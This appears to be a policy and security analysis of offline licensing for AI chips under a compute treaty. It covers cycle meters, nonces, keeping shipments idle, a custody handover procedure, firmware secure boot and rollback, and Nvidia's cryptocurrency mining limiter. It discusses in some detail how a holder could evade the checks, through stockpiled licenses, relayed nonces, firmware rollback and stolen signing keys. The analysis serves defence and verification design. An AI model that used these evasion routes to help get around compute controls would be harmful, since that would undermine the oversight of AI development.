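Even a meter on the right clock could give false readings if someone tampered with the wires that carry its signals. Petrie considers this hard to prevent in general. Following Kulp and colleagues, he recommends taking several measurements and checking that they agree, for instance by comparing the chip's different hardware clocks.

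Petrie adds that a failed check must have a destructive consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the current license. If it only produced an error message, an attacker could keep adjusting the interference until the readings matched. With this penalty, the attacker could lose up to 6.8 days of computing on each failed attempt. His 2025 paper applies the idea within the checking circuits. Each circuit could have several counters for the same allowance, so altering one would not be enough, and detectors could reset the allowance in response to an attempt to disrupt the circuit with a sudden change in voltage.

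Comparing clocks is less conclusive on a chip that often changes speed. If an AI chip could legitimately run anywhere between half and full speed, a meter slowed to half speed would look normal when compared with a fixed-rate timer. The license would then allow twice the intended work.

A count of arithmetic operations would help detect a cycle meter that runs slow, because a chip can perform only so many operations in one cycle. For an H100 doing the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the limit is about 600,000. If the counters showed 1.2 million operations per cycle, the meter must be missing at least half the cycles. But real workloads rarely reach the limit. If the meter counted only half the cycles, a job running at 40% of the limit would appear to run at 80%, and the check would not detect the slowdown.

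The cycle meter can also be checked against energy use. Petrie and Aarne say that power measurements are difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and an existing flexHEG prototype uses them. A chip whose cycle meter had almost stopped while it drew close to full power would be suspicious. An attacker would have to falsify every measurement consistently, which is harder than altering one. The check is less useful if the power sensor is outside the protected part of the system, because the holder can replace it.

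A false alarm that halts one chip could hold up a large training run. Loose tolerances would avoid false alarms but make cheating easier. None of the proposals includes figures for this tradeoff, and engineers would probably need measurements from working chips to set them.

### Allowances that end with the power

In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses any remaining allowance when it powers off. An owner who restarted a chip one day into the example license would lose the other 5.8 days. Petrie accepts this as a drawback, because keeping the allowance would require non-volatile memory that the chip could rewrite but an outsider couldn't, whereas the 2025 design erases the allowance deliberately.

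Loss of power is the simplest of the three limits for a chip that should be idle while unplugged. It needs no clock, battery or record of the date, and it takes effect as soon as the power goes off. However, the chip should set the allowance to zero when it starts, because its memory may not have emptied. Petrie and Aarne similarly note that restarting a chip clears its data only if the power stays off long enough for the contents of memory to disappear.

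Clearing the allowance doesn't necessarily clear unused licenses. In the 2024 design, the chip keeps those in non-volatile memory, so it loads the next one after a power cut. A chip with ten unused licenses would have 68 days of computing available after restarting. The 2025 design avoids this if the chip generates a new random nonce each time it starts, because any license issued for the previous nonce becomes useless.

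Petrie's alternative nonce, built from a fixed ID and a stored counter, is less safe in this respect. The counter advances only when the chip uses a license, so switching off the power would not change the nonce. A license that someone had requested but not yet loaded would therefore still work months later. Advancing the counter at every start as well would prevent this, but it would use up more of the chip's permanent memory.

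The holder could also preserve the chip's allowance by keeping it powered with a battery or generator. If the meter counted clock cycles, the example license would still run out after 6.8 days, even if the chip did nothing, as long as its clock kept running. Petrie's 2025 design counts only authorized operations, so an idle chip with power could keep its allowance indefinitely.

A license could combine all three limits and end at whichever came first. The date would end unused licenses, the meter would limit work while the chip was on, and the loss of power would cancel any remaining allowance. But each limit adds a way for an honest owner's chip to stop. If the license had an expiry date, a dead clock battery could halt a chip with several days of allowance left. Petrie's design combines a random nonce, a meter and an allowance that starts at zero, so it has no clock that could fail or that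 a holder could manipulate.

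## Does withholding licenses keep chips idle in transit and storage

If the license check works as designed, withholding new licenses keeps a chip idle only after it has used up its allowance and its owner has no valid licenses left to load. A chip that leaves a data center with a week of allowance can do a week of work in transit, and the issuer has no reliable way to take that allowance back.

### Conditions for an idle shipment

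A chip on a journey could spend allowance it already has, load a license that someone saved, or load one that the issuer signs while the chip is away. It could also do whatever work an expired chip is still capable of, or it might have no license check at all. To keep a whole shipment idle, the issuer and inspectors would have to make sure that:

1. no chip has any allowance left when it departs;
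2. nobody holds an unused license that one of the chips would accept;
3. the issuer signs no license for these chips until they arrive;
4. a chip without a license can't do useful AI work;
5. every chip in the shipment has the license check.

Shipments would likely mix chips with and without built-in controls for years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that 20.2 million advanced AI chips have already been made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect large stocks of older chips to remain in use even after governments require built-in controls on new ones. They propose registering the older chips and hope to recall and retrofit some of them.

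A small share of unlocked chips could be enough to break a treaty. At the top speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, one chip performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day and would take about 11,700 days to complete a training run at their draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. During a 30-day journey, 390 unlocked chips could do the same work, and they would make up less than 4% of a shipment of 10,000.

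### A shipment of 10,000 chips

Suppose 10,000 chips like the H100 spend 30 days between two monitored data centers. If they ran the whole time, they would do 300,000 chip-days of work. With licenses measured in clock cycles, the most they could do at full speed is

N × min(T, a + kL)

where N is the number of chips, T is the length of the journey in days, a is the running time left in each chip, k is the number of unused licenses for each chip, and L is how many days each license lasts. Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts about 6.8 days, so one unused license per chip would allow 10,000 × 6.8 = 68,000 chip-days.

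The table applies the same reasoning to other cases. Its figures are original calculations, not taken from a published proposal. The last column compares the work with the draft treaty's limit on a single training run.

| Condition of each chip at departure | Possible work in chip-days | Share of the journey | Multiple of the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unused cycle license | 68,000 | 23% | 5.8 |
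| Four unused cycle licenses | 272,000 | 91% | 23 |
| A dated license with three days left, sound clock | 30,000 | 10% | 2.6 |
| The same dated license, stopped clock | 300,000 | 100% | 26 |
| No license, slowed to 1% of full speed | 3,000 | 1% | 0.26 |
| Allowance clears at power-off, no usable licenses, issuer refuses new ones | 0 | 0% | 0 |

One leftover license per chip would allow almost six training runs at the limit, while the slowed chips could do only about a quarter of one run. But Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for post-training (further training of an existing model), and the slowed chips could perform 2.6 times that many.

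All of these figures are maximums, because unpacking, installing and repacking a diverted shipment would take time. If that took 15 of the 30 days, the chips could do at most 150,000 chip-days of work, which is not enough to use up four licenses per chip. One license per chip would still allow the full 68,000 chip-days, because a cycle license doesn't run down while the chip is off. A dated license with three days left would probably expire before the chips were running, if the clock was reliable.

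The holder would also need a place to run the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A building that houses them needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot unless someone has carefully hidden it. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable external cooling.

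The license check therefore matters most for shipments of a few hundred to a few thousand chips, which would be hard to find once diverted. A shipment of 1,000 chips with one unused license each could do 6,800 chip-days of work. That is a little over half a training run at the limit, so two such shipments could together complete a run.

### Licenses saved for later

Owners could also save licenses to use after the issuer stops signing new ones, which Petrie calls "license stockpiling". He proposes that the issuer require evidence that earlier licenses were used before granting more. This relies on remote attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state.

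The chip's highest used license ID would show how many licenses remain. If the issuer has signed licenses up to number 40 and the chip reports 38, the owner has two left, worth 13.6 days. Petrie gives this kind of attestation only medium importance, which seems reasonable for deterring theft. But it is essential for a shipment that has to stay idle, because otherwise the issuer can't tell how much work the chips could still do.

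Attestation limits the reserve of unused licenses but doesn't eliminate it. Any owner who wants to avoid interruptions will keep at least one license ready, so a chip would normally ship with an unused license unless someone dealt with that license first.

The owner could use up the remaining licenses before departure. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of a transfer, which is long enough to use up two of Petrie's example licenses but not three. An issuer that relied on this notice period would have to limit each chip to two outstanding licenses at any time.

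Cancelling them would be faster. The issuer could sign a license with a higher ID than any before it and an allowance of zero. After loading it, the chip would reject every earlier license as out of date. Petrie does not describe such a license, and his firmware would have to accept an allowance of zero. On a chip that counts licenses by burning fuses, cancelling ten licenses would also burn as many fuses as using them. The owner would have no reason to load a cancellation license voluntarily, so the issuer would need a new attestation to confirm it had taken effect.

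Neither method helps if the chips have to be moved urgently. Scher and colleagues allow emergency transfers for safety or security, with notice given as soon as practicable. If a flood threatened a data center, its chips would leave with whatever licenses their owner already had. To keep 10,000 chips below the limit for one training run, the leftover allowance would always have to be less than about 28 hours per chip.

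Such a small reserve would give owners little time to restore a broken connection to the issuer. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last long enough for this, perhaps several days. But anyone who diverted the chips could use that longer reserve too.

Clearing the reserve allowance at power-off and generating a new random nonce at each restart mostly avoids this conflict. The reserve would protect the owner during a licensing outage but would not last through a normal shipment.

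The allowance in Petrie's 2025 design grows each time the chip accepts a license. Unless the issuer limited renewals or the chip capped the allowance, an owner could build up weeks of it and keep the chip powered from a generator on the truck. Inspectors would therefore have to see the power go off themselves rather than rely on a report.

### Licenses requested on the way

Even a chip shipped without a license could obtain one in transit, because the chip does not detect its location and its owner relays the license request. Petrie (2024) suggests that license applications could include the chip's location, but the owner would supply that information.

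If someone diverted a truck and powered up the chips, an accomplice at a monitored data center could submit the chips' nonces as if the chips were there. At about 10 kilobytes per chip, the nonces for all 10,000 chips would total 100 megabytes, about the size of a short video. If the issuer approved the requests, the chips would run even though every part of the license check had worked.

A device ID in each license would prevent this only if the issuer knew which IDs to refuse, so the issuer would need a list of the device IDs of all chips in transit or storage (a custody record).

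An owner might fill the crates with scrap and leave the declared chips running in the data center. Those chips would still stop when their allowance ran out, because the issuer would refuse renewals based on each chip's identity instead of its location.

If the issuer kept a list of chips to refuse, a chip left off the list by clerical error would still get licenses. Approving only chips that inspectors had confirmed as installed would be safer, because a chip missing from the record would not run. Honest owners whose chips were omitted by mistake would have to wait for someone to correct the record.

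The record would also have to be more current than the chip registers in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days, so a 30-day journey could begin and end between two updates, and the issuer would have to work from the transfer notices instead. The license system would also need an ID for every chip, but the registers include serial numbers only "where available".

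An issuer with 10,000 requests needs to know the status of every chip, so checking a random sample, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes for shipping papers, would not be enough to compile this list.

A larger gap is that an owner could move chips without declaring it. The record would still show them as installed, and the issuer would keep renewing their licenses. Several proposals would cut off the chips once someone discovered the move, but the chips could keep working until then. Petrie would stop licensing chips that an inspector found to be missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest disabling chips found away from their registered location, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would deny renewal to chips moved to a prohibited jurisdiction.

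A location check at each renewal could reveal some undeclared moves. Ansari describes a method in which trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometers away. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check could show that a chip was no longer near its registered site, but it could not distinguish a data center from a nearby warehouse. It also needs a live connection, which offline licensing was meant to avoid.

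### A handover procedure

Recent work on AI agreements describes most of the measures needed to keep a declared shipment of chips idle, but it generally treats licensing and custody separately. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which include offline licensing. They class offline licensing as a way to prevent violations inside monitored facilities. They discuss shipments separately and note that obtaining chips during transport becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls. For that problem they list tracking and transfer controls, not licenses.

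Al Ramiah and colleagues describe licensing and chain of custody as separate mechanisms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors at transfers in one article and remote deactivation of chips in another. Aarne and Petrie come closer to linking the two mechanisms by listing license refusal among their measures for tracking chips. None of these proposals seems to specify what should happen to a chip's licenses during a declared journey.

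A procedure that combined the pieces might look like this:

1. **Notice.** The owner sends the issuer the device IDs, the route and the departure date. The issuer stops signing licenses that would last beyond that date.
2. **Clearing.** The owner uses up or cancels every outstanding license.
3. **Attestation.** Each chip signs a report of its firmware version, its highest used license ID and its total use so far. The report includes a nonce from the inspectors, so the owner can't submit an old one.
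4. **Power-off.** Inspectors watch the power go off and wait long enough for the chips' memory to clear.
5. **Sealing.** Inspectors match the chips to the list and seal the crates. The issuer records the chips as in custody and refuses all requests for them.
6. **Shipping.** The sender and receiver follow the agreed route and record each change of custody.
7. **Arrival.** Inspectors check the seals before anyone opens the crates. After installation, each chip answers a new challenge, and the inspectors compare its report with the one from before departure.
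8. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.
9. **Release.** The issuer signs the first new license for each chip and removes it from the custody record.

The attestation and the power-off would have to happen in one supervised session. Otherwise, the owner could load another license after the chip had reported that it had none left. The issuer should also start refusing license requests before the power-off rather than when the truck leaves, since chips may wait in a loading bay for days.

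On arrival, the chips would have to answer the inspectors' challenge without a license. An unlicensed chip in Petrie's 2024 design can still request a license, so it should be possible to let it sign a report too. The chips would need power and cooling first, so the arrival check might happen days after delivery, and the chips would have to remain in custody until then.

The random sample can be small and still detect cheating on the scale of a large training run. Aarne and Petrie apply the standard formula for random checks to chip production. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the share of chips inspected and n is the number altered. If inspectors examined 100 of the 10,000 chips and someone had altered 390, the chance of finding at least one would be about 98%. With only ten altered chips, it would be about 10%. Both figures assume that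 inspectors would recognize an altered chip and that nobody could predict which chips they would pick.

New chips would be simpler because they have never been licensed. They could leave the factory with no allowance and receive their first license after installation. However, manufacturers test finished chips extensively, and Aarne and Petrie would add independent tests at other facilities. Those tests would need either small licenses or a restricted test mode. An unused test license, like any other unused license, would have to be cancelled before shipping.

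Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and chip registries as possible in the near term, both well ahead of hardware off-switches. Inspectors could already seal and count chips at both ends of a journey, but without the license check they would have to rely on watching the shipment in between. Koopmanschap and Barten note that offline licensing would reduce the need for inspectors' continuing involvement. On a month-long journey, for example, inspectors could do most of their work on the first and last days.

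### Short journeys and long storage

The full procedure may be excessive for a short trip, since using up two weeks of licenses first would take much longer than the trip itself. Nobody could realistically unpack, install, run and repack 10,000 chips in two days, though in theory that many chips could do 20,000 chip-days of work in that time, enough for 1.7 training runs at the limit. For a truck journey between nearby sites, clearing the allowance at power-off and checking that the shipment arrived on time might be enough.

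Keeping chips idle is harder when they are stored for several years. Over three years, 10,000 chips running continuously would do almost 11 million chip-days of work. One unused cycle license per chip would cover less than 1% of that time, but the holder could still run the same 68,000 chip-days of work whenever they chose.

A slowdown to 1% of normal speed might be tolerable on a short journey but not in long-term storage. At that speed, 10,000 chips do as much work as 100 normal ones and would reach the training limit in about 117 days. Over three years, they could reach it nine times. Chips in long-term storage would therefore need a complete stop or another protection besides the slowdown.

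The building's power connection could provide that protection by limiting how many chips can run at once. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, a warehouse with a 100-kilowatt connection could run only about 100 of them. Inspectors could check the connection's capacity without touching the chips. Like the slowdown, this limit would not rule out a banned run, since 100 chips could still complete one in about four months, but inspectors who visited every month would have several chances to notice.

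Long storage also gives the holder more time to look for a way around the lock, and stored chips miss firmware updates that would fix known flaws. But chips lose value as they age, and Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. An owner with no plans for old chips might prefer to have inspectors certify their destruction instead of paying to guard them.

### Evidence that the chips did nothing

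Even if withholding licenses keeps chips idle, the issuer's log doesn't prove that they stayed idle. The log could show that the issuer signed no licenses for 10,000 device IDs in June, but the chips might have had allowance left over from earlier licenses, or someone might have broken the license check. A dishonest issuer could also sign a license and leave it out of the log.

If other methods can't provide enough assurance about a group of chips, the draft treaty requires that the chips be off and that inspectors or another approved method continually verify that they stay off. Withholding licenses would not meet this requirement on its own, because it gives the other side a reason to expect that the chips are idle but no way to check.

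The chips could provide some of the evidence. If a chip's highest used license ID is the same on arrival as at departure, it loaded no new license on the way, but it could still have used the remaining allowance from an old license or run in a slowed state. A usage counter that the holder couldn't reset would reveal both. Counting how often the chip had started would be even simpler, since the arrival check should be the only new start.

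Aarne and Petrie propose that chips log when they go on and off, and that owners explain any period without power, because someone might switch off a chip in a data center to tamper with it. For a chip in transit or storage, inspectors would instead want an explanation for any period when it was on. In a 2025 paper, Petrie suggests a more detailed record, in which the chip's checking circuits would attest to the computations they had allowed, but leaves it to future work.

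These records come from the hardware being checked, so someone able to defeat the license check might also be able to alter the usage counter. A seal on the crate would give separate evidence, because compromising a chip doesn't repair a broken seal. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips in the crate hadn't been swapped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests supporting custody checks with video cameras and unique IDs that are hard to fake.

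Seals are practical on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. If 10,000 AI chips were shipped eight to a server, sealing every server would take 1,250 seals, about 5% of the agency's total. Sealing only the shipping containers would take far fewer.

A broken seal would show that someone had opened a crate but not what they did with the chips. Customs officers, for example, might have had a legitimate reason to look inside. Inspectors would then have to rely on the usage counters and a closer examination of the chips to decide whether anyone had used them.

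## What happens if the firmware that checks licenses is bypassed

In Petrie's 2024 design, the license check is part of the firmware, so it works only if the chip runs that firmware. Someone who could start the chip with firmware that skips the check would not need to forge a license or slow the meter. The chips could then compute for the whole journey, even if they left the data center with no allowance and the issuer refused every new license. The usage counters and signed reports that inspectors would rely on at arrival might also be false if the same firmware produces them.

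### How a chip controls which firmware it runs

Secure boot has to begin with code that nobody can replace. The H100 and the generation after it contain a small security processor whose first instructions are in read-only memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. When the power comes on, this processor starts automatically, checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, and runs it only if the signature is genuine. That piece then checks and starts the one after it.

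The driver, a program on the host computer that operates the chip, supplies this later firmware each time the chip starts. The owner controls the host computer and so chooses the firmware, and the chip can only accept or reject it. If the chip checked only signatures, it would accept any version the manufacturer had ever signed, including versions that predate the license check.

Rollback protection prevents a chip from running old firmware by setting a minimum version number that can go up but not down. Nvidia calls this method "ratcheting" in its documentation for automotive computers. Each time the chip starts, it compares the software's version with the minimum stored in a fuse and blocks any older version.

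Installing new firmware doesn't necessarily raise the minimum version a chip will accept. Suppose the license check first appears in version 20, and an owner installs it on a chip whose minimum is still 12. The chip now requires a license, but it would still accept version 15, which has no license check. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the minimum when they install the licensing firmware, and factories to raise it before selling new chips.

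Remote attestation would let inspectors learn a chip's current firmware version and the minimum version it can run. Each chip signs its report with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. Petrie recommends adding the minimum version to the report if existing chips leave it out. Otherwise, a chip could correctly report version 20 during an inspection and then start version 15 afterward.

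Even a complete report describes the chip only at the moment the chip signs it. A holder who managed to run other firmware could use the chip for three weeks, restart it with the official version and pass the arrival check. A count of the chip's starts would reveal this only if the permanent start-up code kept the count, because firmware that skipped the license check could also skip the counter.

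### What Nvidia documents about its chips

Nvidia (2022) says only that the PCIe version of the H100, a card that plugs into a server, supports secure boot. Petrie quotes a more detailed product brief for another version, the H100 NVL. In that version, a component called the CEC checks the firmware before the chip can start and provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs protected memory to store the minimum firmware version allowed, so the H100 must have all the features he considers essential for licensing.

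That inference seems sound, but it doesn't show how well the memory would resist tampering by the chip's owner. The brief describes the CEC as a device that permits the chip to start, so it may be a separate part on the circuit board. If so, an owner might be able to replace the part that stores the minimum version.

Nvidia describes how its firmware protections expanded through the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, continues the same approach.

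| Generation | Firmware protections that Nvidia describes |
|---|---|
| Volta | Authentication of the start-up firmware |
| Turing and Ampere | Encrypted firmware, revocation of firmware, defenses against deliberately induced faults |
| Hopper | A root of trust inside the chip, and signed reports of what the chip started |
| Blackwell | The same security processor and the same attestation process as Hopper |

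*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Hopper and Blackwell chips run only firmware signed by Nvidia and that hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, checking a single Blackwell chip takes the same steps as checking a Hopper chip.

It is less clear whether the hardware blocks a rollback to older firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns operators of certain Hopper servers that after installing firmware 1.8.0 or later, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". A license issuer would need to know whether this means that the hardware would refuse the older version or only that Nvidia advises against it.

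Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks the system should resist, but they leave "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Someone who diverted a shipment of licensed chips could attempt those attacks. They also write that vendors give buyers ways to detect meaningful changes to hardware during shipping. With operating licenses, however, the buyer might be the one making the changes, so inspectors would have to check the hardware themselves.

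Outsiders would also struggle to verify how well the protections work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Ansari thinks there is a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

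### How the protection could fail

If the minimum firmware version a chip accepts is too low, its owner can go back to an older version that has no license check. The issuer could prevent this by refusing to sign a chip's first license until the chip attests that its minimum is high enough. Owners of chips already sold might never install the update that adds the check. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment in future purchases.

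Honest owners may have reasons to resist too. On its compatibility page, Nvidia tells operators using one mode to install firmware 1.7.0, because 1.6.0 can make a chip disappear from its host computer during start-up. An operator who updates and discovers a fault like this would normally go back to the previous version. Rollback protection prevents this, so operators may want to test each release for weeks before raising the minimum version.

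Secure boot checks who signed the firmware, not whether the code is correct. If a signed version contains a mistake that lets someone take control of the chip after it starts, that version still passes every signature check. Rollback protection helps only after the manufacturer has released a fix and each chip has installed it and raised the minimum version it accepts. Petrie warns that until then, attackers could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

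He recommends thorough testing before each release. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also using formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as intended, for the most critical components. Proving this for all of a chip's firmware would probably be impractical, but a license check is a small program. However, the proof would also have to cover any other code that could alter the check's memory, because an attacker could use a flaw in that code to bypass even a correct license check.

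Protected areas of ordinary processors have a poor security record. Ansari cites repeated attacks on SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs, as evidence that such protection is hard to make robust.

An attacker with the manufacturer's private signing key could sign firmware that has no license check, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. Petrie adds that an attacker wouldn't need to steal the key if they could persuade an employee to plant a hidden weakness in the firmware or sign a modified version. A government could also order a manufacturer on its territory to sign special firmware for the government's own chips. In a treaty between the United States and China, China would obviously worry about this with American chips.

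Requiring a second signature on firmware, from another party to the treaty, would make theft and misuse of signing keys harder. Petrie suggests multiple signatures for licenses, and the same idea would work for firmware. If a key leaked, the manufacturer could revoke it, but the revocation would reach a chip only through an update. Until then, a chip in a sealed crate would still accept firmware signed with the stolen key.

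A workload or setting can avoid the license check even when the official firmware is running correctly. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns off its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. If a license meter relied on those counters, an owner could stop it by choosing this supported mode. To prevent this, the meter would need its own access to the counters in every mode.

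The Linux kernel documentation also describes settings that change a chip's behavior without a firmware update, including whether confidential mode is on. Inspectors would therefore need a report of the chip's settings as well as its firmware version.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how people used its graphics cards, and the restriction lasted less than two years. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which then meant doing many repetitive calculations for a reward. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The driver would detect signs of Ethereum mining and slow it down, without slowing games. The card went on sale on 25 February.

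PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* recalled that Nvidia had described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. In March 2021, Nvidia itself released a driver that lifted the mining limit on the GeForce RTX 3060. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported on 16 March that driver 470.05, a version for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the throttling code. Nvidia confirmed that it had included code meant for internal development and withdrew the driver.

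By then anyone could copy the driver. The cards accepted it because its signature was genuine, and Smith pointed out that it had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. Some other checks still worked, and the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred. The limit had lasted less than three weeks when the manufacturer broke it.

Nvidia's fix was a form of rollback protection that applied only to new cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 would need driver 466.27 or later, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Driver 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number. A chip that compared only those numbers would have treated the faulty driver as the newer one, so rollback protection needs a separate counter that rises with every security fix. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080,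 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, shipping from late May. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would not change.

The mining software company NiceHash then worked around the limit without Nvidia's help. By August 2021 its software could reach 70% of a card's full speed. On 7 May 2022 the company announced a complete unlock for some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* listed only two limited models that the unlock did not cover. Less than two weeks later, those two could mine at 90% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

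Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining on 15 September 2022, which left the limit with no purpose, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* noted. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), citing a user's test, reported that by 13 October Nvidia had removed the limit in driver 522.25 without mentioning this in the release notes. The limit had existed for almost 20 months, but for the last five it had slowed hardly anyone who installed the right software.

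The restriction also made Nvidia a target. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and threatened to leak stolen data unless Nvidia removed the mining limit. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that the leak included two certificates for signing drivers and programs. Both had expired, but they could still make malicious software look genuine to Windows. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* describes samples of such software that researchers collected. The certificates served a different purpose from the keys that chips use to check firmware at start-up, but a company whose signature can unlock millions of chips should expect thieves to look for those keys too.

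As Petrie argues, a license check would be simpler than the mining limit, but that simplicity would not protect against a mistaken release. If a manufacturer signed a development version of its firmware that lacked the license check, chips would accept it, just as the RTX 3060 accepted driver 470.05.

### One flaw for every chip

NiceHash had to find its workaround only once, and after that its customers could install the software. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, raises the same problem as an objection to hardware controls on AI chips. If every chip has the same software flaw, an attack on one works on all of them. He argues that the effort needed to defeat the controls should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, for example by requiring attackers to extract a different secret key from each one.

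The average cost of unlocking a chip is roughly

F ÷ N + c

where F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips and c is the cost of applying it to each one. Suppose developing a firmware attack costs $10 million and applying it costs almost nothing. For 100 chips, that is $100,000 each, about three times the price of an H100. For 10,000 chips, it is $1,000 each. If each chip also needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the total for 10,000 chips would rise from $10 million to $210 million. These amounts are invented, but they show why a large shipment is the worst place to rely on a shared piece of software.

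Rohlf expects states to extract and study the firmware, and to target its source code and the engineers who write it. He acknowledges that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones, has largely withstood attacks. But he thinks an adversary would invest far more in unlocking AI chips than anyone has spent on unlocking phones, so the controls would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value.

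CNAS and Petrie propose several measures that partly answer this objection, though neither was replying to Rohlf. Petrie shares Rohlf's main criterion, that it is most important to stop attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. CNAS recommends a staged rollout, in which governments would first rely on the controls where attackers are weak and move to harder settings as the technology improves. It also proposes hiring teams to attack the chips and paying rewards for reported flaws, starting with a public prize for weaknesses found in chips already on sale. Petrie wants the reviewers to be independent of the manufacturers, who might prefer a cheap design that causes customers few problems.

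Rewards for reporting flaws would probably attract academics and security companies, but could hardly match what a flaw is worth to a determined state. At the price Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s are worth about $310 million. A government that wanted to use them secretly would have good reason to keep a flaw to itself.

CNAS also proposes forcing updates. Its security module would block any chip without current firmware, so owners would have to install each fix to keep using their chips. Rohlf doubts that updates would go smoothly when the adversary holds the hardware. The license issuer could also press owners to update by refusing to sign new licenses for chips with outdated firmware, but this wouldn't work on an owner who has already found a way to run chips without a license.

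Firmware licensing could still be useful against weaker adversaries. A smuggler would need a reliable unlock for every chip sold, and a cloud company that bypassed the check would risk its future supply of chips. CNAS suggests early firmware versions as an extra precaution for exports to places where diversion is likely. Petrie sees firmware as a first step that could be ready within a year, followed in two to four years by a hardware version that uses the same licenses. Neither argument gives a treaty partner much reason to trust firmware alone to stop a state that is secretly diverting chips.

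### Why transit and storage favor the attacker

An attacker could spend years working out how to unlock chips of the same model that they already own, and open the crates only when the method works. A short journey limits how long they can use the diverted chips, but they can do this preparation before the journey begins.

The holder can also attack the chips in private. Monitoring in a data center might reveal that a chip was restarting repeatedly or using power without a valid license, but nobody watches a chip in a diverted crate unless someone has arranged cameras. If the attack uses only software, inspectors who examine a random sample may find no physical trace. Broken seals would still show that someone had opened the crates.

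A chip that is switched off can't receive an update. If a researcher finds a flaw a month after chips are packed for shipping, the manufacturer might fix it within days, but the packed chips would still have the old firmware. When the holder switches one on, nothing on the chip indicates that a fix exists, and the published fix may help the holder work out what the flaw was. Giving firmware an expiry date would be one remedy, but it would require a trusted clock that kept running during storage.

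The risk therefore grows with time. Suppose serious flaws in a particular firmware version come to light at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one coming to light would be about 4% during a 30-day journey, 22% over six months, and 78% over three years. The true rate for license-checking firmware is unknown, and these figures leave out flaws that an attacker has already found and kept secret.

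The handover procedure should therefore include installing the newest reviewed firmware and raising the minimum version just before the power goes off. A stricter option would be to raise the minimum above every version released so far, so that no existing firmware would run. The manufacturer would sign a new version only when the chips were due to restart. The chips would have to be designed to allow this, and the new version would have to work only on those chips, or a release meant for one shipment would unlock all the others. This option would not protect against a flaw in the permanent start-up code, which no update can repair.

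### AI models that find flaws

By 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software and greatly speeding up the search. More conventional automated tools have also become effective against protected hardware. Ansari cites research in which such tools independently rediscovered flaws in the protected areas of small processors that people had found only by hand.

Defenders can use the same models before attackers do. A manufacturer has the source code and can spend weeks searching each version for flaws with AI models before signing it. AI could also help write the formal proofs that O'Gara and colleagues recommend. Attackers usually have to start from the compiled firmware, which is harder to understand, but AI models help with that too.

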